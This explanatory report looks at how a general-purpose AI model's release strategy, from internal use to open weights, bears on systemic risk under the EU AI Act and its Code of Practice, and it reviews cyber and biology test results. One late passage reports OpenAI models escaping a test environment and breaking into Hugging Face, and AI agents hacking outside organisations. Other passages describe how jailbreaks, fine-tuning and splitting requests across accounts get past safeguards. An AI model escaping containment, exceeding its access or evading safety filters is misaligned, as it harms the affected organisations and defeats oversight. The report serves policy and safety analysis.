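# Release and distribution strategy as a factor in the systemic risk of general-purpose AI

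## Ways to release a model, and what the AI Act says about them

The release and distribution strategy of an AI model is its developer's choice of who gets access to the model, in what form, in what order and on what terms. A company can keep a model on its own servers and sell access to it, publish its files for anyone to download, or choose an arrangement in between. EU law treats this choice as one factor in how much harm a very capable model could do across society. The main law is the AI Act, a regulation that the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 is a voluntary document on how developers can meet some of the Act's requirements. Both deal with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. The AI Office, part of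 the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to inspect models and fine their providers, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

### From internal use to downloadable weights

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's output is close to what the developers want. To produce an answer, software converts the input into numbers and combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights can be stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files and powerful enough hardware can run the model. They can also change its behaviour by training it further on new examples, which changes the weights.

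Forms of release therefore differ mainly in whether the developer gives out the model's files and, if not, what outsiders can do with the model remotely. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The options below follow this order, from the most developer control to the least, with a separate entry for fine-tuning.

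At the closed end, a developer uses the model only internally. Solaiman's examples are Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher, which outsiders at first knew only from what the companies chose to show. Outsiders can't misuse such a model without stealing it, but they can't examine it either. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that the AI Act doesn't cover internal use. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as placed on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU.

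The next option is vetted access, in which the developer admits chosen users and can expel them. It is often the first step of a staged release, in which the developer widens access as evidence comes in. Staging is a schedule that can end in any form of release, though Solaiman gives it a level of its own. In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms as it went, and the process ended with a downloadable model. Vetting can fail because users share passwords and anyone who receives the weights can pass them on. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

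With general API access, anyone who signs up can send requests to the model through an application programming interface, which lets programs exchange data. The weights stay on the servers of the developer or a host. Solaiman ranks chat websites as one level more closed because they allow less research, but the two offer similar control. Whoever runs the service can log activity, filter requests and answers, limit their number and close accounts. Solaiman notes that these controls can fail because some attacks require only the ability to ask the model questions.

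Some developers also sell fine-tuning through the API. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model further on them, and the customer uses the altered model without holding its weights. Fine-tuning deserves its own step because the customer can now try to train the safeguards away, although the developer can still inspect the examples, refuse the job or switch off the altered model. Solaiman treated it as just an extra function of an API.

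Once the weights are downloadable, the developer can no longer use any of these controls on the copies. Solaiman judges that downloads allow more robust research, but make misuse hard to track and make it easier for users to erode or disable safety controls such as content filters. The main remaining barrier is hardware, since the largest models do not run on a home computer. Her last level, "fully open", adds the training data and other components, as the research group BigScience did with its language model BLOOM. This helps people who want to reproduce a model, but the main loss of control comes earlier, when the weights become downloadable.

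### Systemic risk, and where release comes into it

The release method does not affect whether a model is legally a general-purpose model, because Article 3(63) of the Act defines the category "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository and offering it through an API both count as placing it on the market, and the developer who uploads the model is the provider, not the repository.

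Release matters for a narrower group of models, those with systemic risk. Article 3(65), in the consolidated text of Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. Finally, it must be one that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", meaning through the firms that build on a model and on to their customers. Training largely determines whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but reach and spread depend a good deal on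 release.

According to Recital 110 of the Act, systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach" and are "influenced by" a longer list of conditions, including misuse, reliability, security, autonomy, access to tools, "release and distribution strategies" and "the potential to remove guardrails". Unlike "increase with", "influenced by" gives no direction, so it fits a cautious staged release that lowers risk as well as an open one that raises it. Listing guardrails separately from release makes sense because people can also get round safeguards behind an API, and because the form of release affects things besides safeguards, such as how many people have the model and whether anyone can withdraw it.

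A recital is part of the preamble, where legislators give their reasons. Recitals "do not bind on their own", according to the online guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles. A company therefore cannot breach Recital 110 itself. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is in Article 55, and the recital helps determine what a proper assessment covers. A provider that left release out of its assessment would probably struggle to defend it as complete.

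In July 2026, the same phrase was used for a different purpose in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse or neither intended nor could have foreseen that use. Under its Recital 12, when users get round the safeguards, the provider's corrective measures need only be reasonable given the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". The release strategy therefore limits what a provider can be required to do afterwards. The ban concerns AI systems and not systemic risk, but there is a slight tension between the two recitals. The kind of release that makes correction hardest also lowers the standard of correction,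 so more depends on what the provider does before release.

### How a model gets into the class

Article 51 has two routes to classification. The first is high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes once the computation used in training exceeds 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. In early 2025, the European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros. The provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". That wording refers to the model itself, so a narrow release looks like weak ground for the argument, though Article 52 does not expressly exclude it. The presumption takes no account of release, since the amount of computation used in training is the same whether the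 model is kept on a locked server or posted on a public website.

Under the second route, the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact. Most of the criteria in Annex XIII describe the model itself: its number of parameters, its training data and computation, the kinds of input and output it handles, its test results, and its autonomy and tools. The other two concern its reach. One is its impact on the market, which is presumed to be high, in the annex as adopted in 2024, once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model. The other is its number of registered end-users.

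There is no register of who uses downloaded copies of a model. A repository can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a firm with a million customers, and people also pass the files on and publish altered versions under new names. The user criteria therefore suit models behind an API and work worst for the models that can spread most freely. This matters little for a model already above the compute threshold, but more for a smaller model that becomes very popular as a download. The reach criteria exist for cases close to this one, and the Commission allowed in its answers that models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach. The Commission could still designate such a model on other criteria, but it would have to estimate the reach.

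Carey (2025) argues more broadly in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act's classification turns scientific uncertainty into a flexible and uncertain legal category, and that its yes-or-no test abandons the proportionality usual in risk-based law. His complaint about the test applies with some force to release, because vetted access and a public download differ in degree, which a binary class cannot reflect. The difference can count only later, when a provider already in the class assesses and reduces its risks.

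These rules have not changed since 2025. The Digital Omnibus amends Articles 50 and 56 but not the classification rules and duties in Articles 51 to 55. The Commission could still change the threshold without a new law, because Article 51(3) lets it do so by delegated act. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that made reviewing the threshold a priority for the year and set aside the systemic-risk criteria. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were about to pass the threshold. Nobody seems to be prioritizing the problem of how to count users of downloaded models.

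### Open-source and open-weight

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence allows. The Act exempts a stricter category, open-source models, from some duties. Under Article 53(2), providers need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for firms that build on the model if it has a free and open-source licence and its weights, architecture and usage information are public. Non-EU providers of such models also need not appoint a representative in the EU. The reasoning is that publication already supplies much of the transparency that the documents are meant to provide. Publication reveals little about training data, so providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

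The exemption stops at models with systemic risk. Publishing weights can stand in for a technical file, but it cannot stand in for reducing a danger. In its answers the Commission acknowledged that opening advanced models may bring large benefits, including for safety research, and added that users can more easily circumvent or remove risk mitigations once a model is open-source. (Whether the exemption should stop there is in dispute.)

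The Commission's guidelines also settle what counts as an open-source licence. It must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and if one of these rights is missing the exemption falls away. Disqualifying terms include:

- limits to research or non-commercial use;
- bans on redistribution;
- a requirement to get a separate licence above a certain number of users;
- separate commercial licences for specific uses.

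Charging for the model also rules out the exemption, even if the payment is indirect, such as a compulsory support contract. A licence may require credit to the original authors and may restrict dangerous uses, as long as the restriction is proportionate and non-discriminatory.

Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is open-weight but not open-source in the Act's sense. Meta has long described its Llama models as open source, and people can download the weights. But under the Llama 4 licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. User thresholds like this are on the Commission's list. Meta's use policy also withholds rights to the Llama 4 models from individuals and companies based in the EU. The distinction hardly matters for risk, because a clause aimed at Meta's largest competitors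 does not stop anyone from downloading the files and removing the safeguards.

The Act also does not usually hold someone who modifies a downloaded model responsible as its provider. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that means more than 3.3 × 10^24, and the Commission expected few modifications to meet the test for now. Below that threshold, the original developer remains the only provider with systemic-risk duties, even though it no longer controls the downloaded copies.

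Recital 112 concerns early notice to the Commission, which a provider must give within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan large training runs well ahead, they can often give notice before training ends. The recital calls this information "especially important" for models that developers plan to release as open-source, because after release the measures needed for compliance "may be more difficult to implement". The same reason would apply equally to an open-weight model under a restrictive licence. Similarly, Recital 114 says providers should carry out the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Once a developer has published the weights, it can no longer change or withhold every copy.

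## How the Code of Practice builds release into risk management

Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a misuser would; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. The article doesn't specify which safeguards suit which kind of release, but providers can turn to the Code for that detail. Independent experts wrote the Code, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

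Only the Code's Safety and Security chapter deals with systemic risk. The chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has ten commitments, each tied to Article 55(1). For each model, a company that signs the Code identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It must complete this cycle at least once before placing the model on the market.

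### Release as a source of risk

Every signatory's list includes the same four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories add any others they find, partly by examining potential sources of risk. Appendix 1.3.3 lists thirteen such sources in a model's configuration and surroundings, including "release and distribution strategies", a phrase taken from Recital 110. Separate entries cover vulnerability to the removal of guardrails, vulnerability to theft or leaks, the number of users, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

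These entries overlap considerably, because publishing the weights also affects the guardrails and the user count, and removes any need to steal the weights. The entries are only "potential" sources of risk, so an open release does not count as a systemic risk in itself, and the signatory has to work out how it could lead to harm. Appendix 1.2.2 helps by naming features that make a risk more systemic, such as growing with the model's reach or causing damage that is difficult or impossible to reverse.

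How a signatory releases a model can also determine when it tests the model. Between full assessments, the signatory must run lighter evaluations at trigger points it chooses, and the Code suggests user access as one basis for choosing them. For example, a company could set a trigger at the point where it expands access from a hundred testers to the general public.

### Capability tiers and the safeguards they call for

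Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to define measurable tiers for each risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. A cyber tier might begin where a model can break into well-defended networks without human help. The signatory may also include other criteria, such as estimates of risk, but it must define the tiers in terms of capability. The same model will therefore usually fall into the same tier whether it is offered through an API or as a download.

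Release therefore mainly affects whether the safeguards are good enough for the risk tier. The signatory has to leave a safety margin for capability gains after the assessment and for people circumventing or deactivating safeguards. Both parts of the margin should be larger for downloadable weights, since outsiders can train the model further.

The release strategy also affects testing. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the relevant misusers. With open weights, those misusers can retrain the model with nobody watching. A signatory that plans an open release should therefore fine-tune a copy for harmful tasks and test that copy. It probably could not match the misusers otherwise, although the Code does not set this out as a special test for open weights. Under Appendix 3.3, the more the release decision depends on a safeguard, the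 more thoroughly the signatory must test it, including against fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals).

Measure 5.1 then requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Its examples differ in how well they survive publication:

- Filtering the training data should last best, because the model never learns the filtered material, though someone could still teach it afterwards.
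- Training the model to refuse certain requests changes the weights, so the refusals come with the download, but the new owner can try to train them away.
- Filters on inputs and outputs run outside the model, so they do not come with the download.

The Code also includes staged access among its example safeguards. This could mean limiting the API to vetted users, widening access as monitoring results come in, or not making the weights downloadable "initially". The word "initially" suggests that the drafters expected some developers to publish the weights eventually. The chapter does not ban open weights or require staged access for every model.

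Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable, it must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and assess the risks again. Foreseeing unacceptable risks matters most for open weights, because the company can't take them back after release. The suggested restrictions include tighter licences, but these won't stop a criminal who already has the weights and ignores the licence.

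### Clauses that treat open weights differently

Commitment 6 requires the signatory to protect its model weights against theft by insiders and by outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This means encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy and limiting who can access them. The commitment ends for a model once its weights are publicly downloadable or the signatory has securely deleted them. The security duties apply in full until then, and the safety duties in Commitment 5 continue afterwards.

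A model is also exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model. The reasoning is probably that a thief would gain little, which is a version of the marginal-risk argument. But the clause does not specify how to compare a model that is weaker overall with one that is weaker only in the dangerous area. And if any developer, even one that never signed the Code, releases a very strong downloadable model, every signatory with a weaker model can drop these security measures without breaching the Code. Article 55 has no such exception, and the Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

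Measure 3.5 makes open release easier in one respect, because publishing a model's weights counts as a way of giving evaluators access. Signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, to its written reasoning if there is any, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can also provide this access through an API, on site or on their own hardware. On a literal reading, publishing only the safeguarded version would not be enough if the company also has one without safeguards, although a skilled evaluator could probably remove them.

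The same measure requires monitoring after release. Some of its suggested methods, such as logging inputs and outputs, depend largely on someone running the model as a service. Others also work for downloaded models, including incident forms and searches of software repositories, known malware and public forums. Under the glossary, this duty ends when the model is retired from the market. That is a poor fit for open weights, because a company could take down its download page and arguably stop monitoring while thousands of copies stay in use.

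Finally, Appendix 2 reduces the requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, usually one that has already been through the full process. The signatory can skip outside evaluations for each risk on which the model qualifies. If it qualifies on every risk, the signatory also need not publish a summary of its report on the model or update the report every six months. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, raise no materially different risk scenario, and have no known difference in features such as safeguards or affordances (roughly, what its setup and surroundings make possible) that could materially increase the risk.

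Appendix 2 does not mention release, so whether an open-weight model could qualify by comparison with a closed one is a matter of interpretation. If the two models are identical, the open one passes on benchmarks, but a scenario in which someone strips out the safeguards and nobody can cut off their access looks materially different. The Code also lists release strategies under affordances and other risk sources. The open model should fail if the closed one was acceptable only because of its filters and account controls, but it could pass if the closed one was acceptable because it was too weak to do serious harm even without safeguards. The comparison is made separately for each risk, so a model might qualify on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks.

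### One model, three releases

A hypothetical model can find unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them with little help. It has reached its developer's high tier for cyber offence. The developer has trained it to refuse requests for attacks and built filters to catch those it fails to refuse.

| Release | Safeguards that remain | What the developer can monitor | What recall could achieve |
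|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users | Refusals, filters, identity checks, contracts, usage limits | All requests, each linked to a known organisation | Ends all access at once, unless the weights have leaked |
| General API | Refusals, filters, usage limits, account bans | All requests, but with weaker knowledge of who sends them | Ends all access at once, unless the weights have leaked |
| Open weights | Data filtering, if any; refusals until someone removes them; licence terms | Public traces such as forums, malware and incident reports, plus whatever hosting firms share | Removes the official files and perhaps some hosted versions; private copies keep working |

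With vetted access, the users might be a few hundred teams that defend banks, hospitals and power grids. They need the model's dangerous skill to find flaws before attackers do, so the developer might relax the model's refusals for them and rely on contracts and logs instead. The main worries are a hijacked account and stolen weights, so Commitment 6 remains important. A developer could plausibly find this risk acceptable.

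A general API is also open to attackers, who might split an attack into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts. The developer would have to show that its filters work against this. If someone gets past the filters after launch, the developer can change them for all users or shut the service down. Neither step undoes an attack that has already happened, and people will still know about any flaw the model has revealed.

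For the open release, the developer should assume that serious attackers will remove the refusals. Filtering the training data helps less here than it might with biological weapons, because defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge of software. The developer would have to show that the risk is acceptable with almost no working safeguards, perhaps because defenders have already fixed the flaws the model can find, or because attackers have equally good tools. If it can't, Measure 4.2 rules out the open release but not the other two.

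A staged release would let the developer give the defenders access first and decide months later whether to publish the weights, at which point it should redo the assessment. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its report on a model when the reasons for calling the risks acceptable no longer hold, for example after a material change in the model's use or affordances. For a deliberate change "to a model", the update must come before the change reaches the market. Publishing existing weights changes the release but arguably not the model, so this deadline may not apply. However, the Code also tells signatories to read its measures in light of their purpose, which favours updating the report before publishing the weights.

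Incident reporting would also be less reliable for the open version. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but these periods begin only when they learn that their model was involved. The developer of the API version might learn this from its logs, while the developer of the open version might never find out.

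### Who has signed, and what the others must do

As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Signatories can still release models openly, and some, including Mistral AI, Google and OpenAI, have published the weights of some of their models.

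Meta refused to sign in July 2025 and was still not on the list. Neither were the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, though the Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear. These absences are a serious gap, especially for open weights. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, describes European companies moving to Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and run on local hardware. It also reports that Chinese model developers stayed out of a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, which Meta did sign. Meta's refusal therefore seems more specific to the general-purpose Code, while the Chinese developers have stayed out of both. The article suggests that they did so partly because signing EU codes could conflict with Chinese limits on exporting the most advanced weights.

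A company that does not sign still has all four duties under Article 55. It must show the Commission by other adequate means that it meets them, and it can't count on the Code's exemptions, such as the one for models weaker than a downloadable rival. In practice the Commission will probably measure it against the Code anyway. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, likewise reads the AI Office as expecting providers either to have signed or to comply with the three chapters in another way. (His firm represents providers in the EU.)

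Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, generally until 2 August 2027, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). If a model is open-weight, people can keep downloading and copying it during those two years.

### What the Commission can do, and has done

The enforcement powers that the Commission gained on 2 August 2026 cover both signatories and non-signatories. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) sets out the powers by article. The Commission can demand information (Article 91), test a model and require access to it (Article 92), and order a provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101), including for misleading answers or refusal of access. A structured dialogue normally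 comes before an order under Article 93, and the Commission can make binding any commitments the provider offers in that dialogue. The Commission calls its more informal technical talks with providers "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies stop people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The question about theft makes little sense for models whose weights are already public,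 and their providers will find the question about monitoring much harder to answer.

Most of the enforcement that has become public concerns OpenAI and Anthropic. By October the EU was investigating both over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). In November the Commission asked them for further details, including how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). One of these cases happened without a release, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The New York Times reported that the Act's general exemption for testing before release left the case's status under the Act unclear, and that the AI Office's safety unit had only about 40 people (cited in Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*,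 2026).

None of these reports mentions a measure against an open-weight model. Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the requests for information, so some may be companies that publish weights. KIberblick reports that the recipients were mostly companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office.

In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, but not for models. Withdrawal aims to stop further supply, and recall aims to get a system back from its users or disable it. Neither the Code nor the Commission's account of its powers covers copies already downloaded, so what an order would mean for them is open to interpretation. The order would bind the provider, which could delete its own files, ask repositories and hosting firms to do the same,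 and publish a warning. It would not remove copies from private computers. Established businesses would probably stop using the model to avoid trouble, so the order might end more legitimate use than misuse.

The Commission therefore has most influence over open weights before publication, but the Code gives it little time to act. A signatory must settle its general safety framework at least two weeks before a release and show it to the AI Office within five business days. The report on the model itself, which explains why the risks are acceptable, is due only by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office can let a company acting in good faith deliver the full version up to 15 business days later, as long as the company sends an interim report without delay. The Code has no approval step. Officials can still demand changes to a model behind an API after reading the report, but people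 may already have copied a downloadable model by then.

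## What publishing the weights changes, and what tests have found

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the power to monitor use, update safeguards, ban users or withdraw the model. How much this matters depends on what people can then do with the model, and most of the recent evidence on that comes from tests of hacking ability.

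### Controls that end and controls that last

The loss of monitoring weakens most of the other controls. A developer that can't see requests doesn't learn which safeguards are failing or who is getting past them, so it has no basis for a ban or a new filter. It can still publish a safer version of the model later, but the people it worries about will keep the old one. Ordinary users benefit from being able to keep the old version too, since nobody else can alter or retire a model they have built a product on.

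Publishing the weights can pass some control to hosting companies, because the largest models need expensive hardware and many people use them through a host. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight in August 2026, according to a Mozilla report cited in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. A host can log, filter and ban just as the developer of a closed model can, but it may not do so. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) spent roughly $200,000 having an open-weight model attack web browsers, and no provider's safeguards stopped them (*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). They used GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, released in August. An attacker who doesn't want a host watching can also rent or buy the hardware.

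After publication, the developer's only remaining safeguards are its choice of training data, the refusals it trained into the model and the licence terms. AISI calls trained refusals "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

With recent models, an attacker may not need to reverse the safeguards. AISI's testers met only occasional refusals, which did not delay them for long. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, though the browser experiments support the same conclusion. Part of the difference reflects Z.ai's effort more than the model's openness, because Z.ai could have trained stronger refusals. These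 would have stopped casual misusers, but probably not anyone able to retrain the model.

Licences can be weaker still. According to the trade site TechInformed, the licence for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products above certain user or revenue thresholds must also carry its branding. Neither condition applies to internal use, so a hacker who runs K3 privately would not trigger them.

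### The lag behind closed models, and preparation time

AISI tested two leading open-weight models of 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had performed about as well. The first part of the study used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how software functions without its source code. Eighteen suited people with a technical background but little security experience, and eight normally required ten years of experience in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task.

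The second part was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to stealing data, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In the network attack, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best closed model even when it came out. The estimate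 of 4 to 7 months therefore applies only to the best open-weight model.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run of the network attack cost about $85 on Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on V4-Pro. The last figure makes V4-Pro look slightly cheaper than it is, because its runs got less far. But on narrow tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, so an attacker could make about 45 times as many attempts with V4-Pro for the same money.

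AISI measures the lag because it gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time. When a closed model reaches a new level of hacking ability, defenders with access to it can look for weaknesses in their own systems and fix them. They have until an open-weight model reaches the same level, because attackers can then use that ability without the safeguards. The preparation time is at most the full lag, and it is shorter if defenders have to wait for access or users have to wait for an update.

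The study has several limits, most of which AISI states itself:

- The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.
- AISI had fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence than the four-month one.
- When a model stalls, the test can't show whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan.
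- AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.
- The results cover hacking only, and AISI warns against applying them to other abilities.

Later measurements gave similar results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged in July that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, and significantly weaker than the best closed US models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* then placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Because the index and AISI's tests differ, this does not show that the gap has widened, but it also gives no sign that the gap has kept closing.

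In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a simulated network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, the two closed OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, people could download a model that can do this in the first half of 2027. That is only an extrapolation, and AISI had cautioned in July that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the largest recent jumps.

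### Kimi K3, tested days before its weights came out

Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model in between, and CAISI (2026) published the joint results on 23 July. Moonshot later released the weights.

The two tests were ExploitBench and The Last Ones. Carnegie Mellon University developed ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores how far the model gets towards a working attack. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI's text does not include this average.

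| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which it reached arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was therefore well behind, but it did complete the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models managed six and seven. A one-in-ten success rate could still be enough for an attacker, who can try again, at least against a target that doesn't notice the failures. The result gives another rough measure of preparation time. The first model to finish The Last Ones was Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview, in April, and an open-weight model first did so about three months later.

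K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. CAISI and AISI switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The table therefore compares the models' capabilities, not what the public can get from them. A criminal might well get more help from a weaker model that answers than from a stronger one that blocks the request.

The agencies called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting setup limited which tests they could run, and their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

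Test results also changed within weeks. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai reports an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

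Z.ai's method may matter more than the score. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. It also says that hacking ability developed faster than it expected. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another group with enough money and skill could have tried something similar. A test done before publication therefore measures what a model can do at that time, and others may later make it more capable. This is a good reason for the safety margin that the Code requires.

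### Evidence of smaller effects

Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI ran the most direct test of what a malicious user could do with published weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a well-resourced malicious user and trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The resulting model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

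The developer was judging its own product, and its finding is not evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. But the method is right for an open release, because testers assume that the safeguards will fail and measure the risk that remains. The finding also shows that this risk can be small.

The evidence for biology comes from people as well as benchmarks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices were randomly assigned to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the work of producing a virus. About 5% of the AI group and about 7% of the internet-only group completed the core set of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and the pooled estimate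 was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The uncertainty around that estimate runs from a modest reduction in the likelihood of success to more than a doubling.

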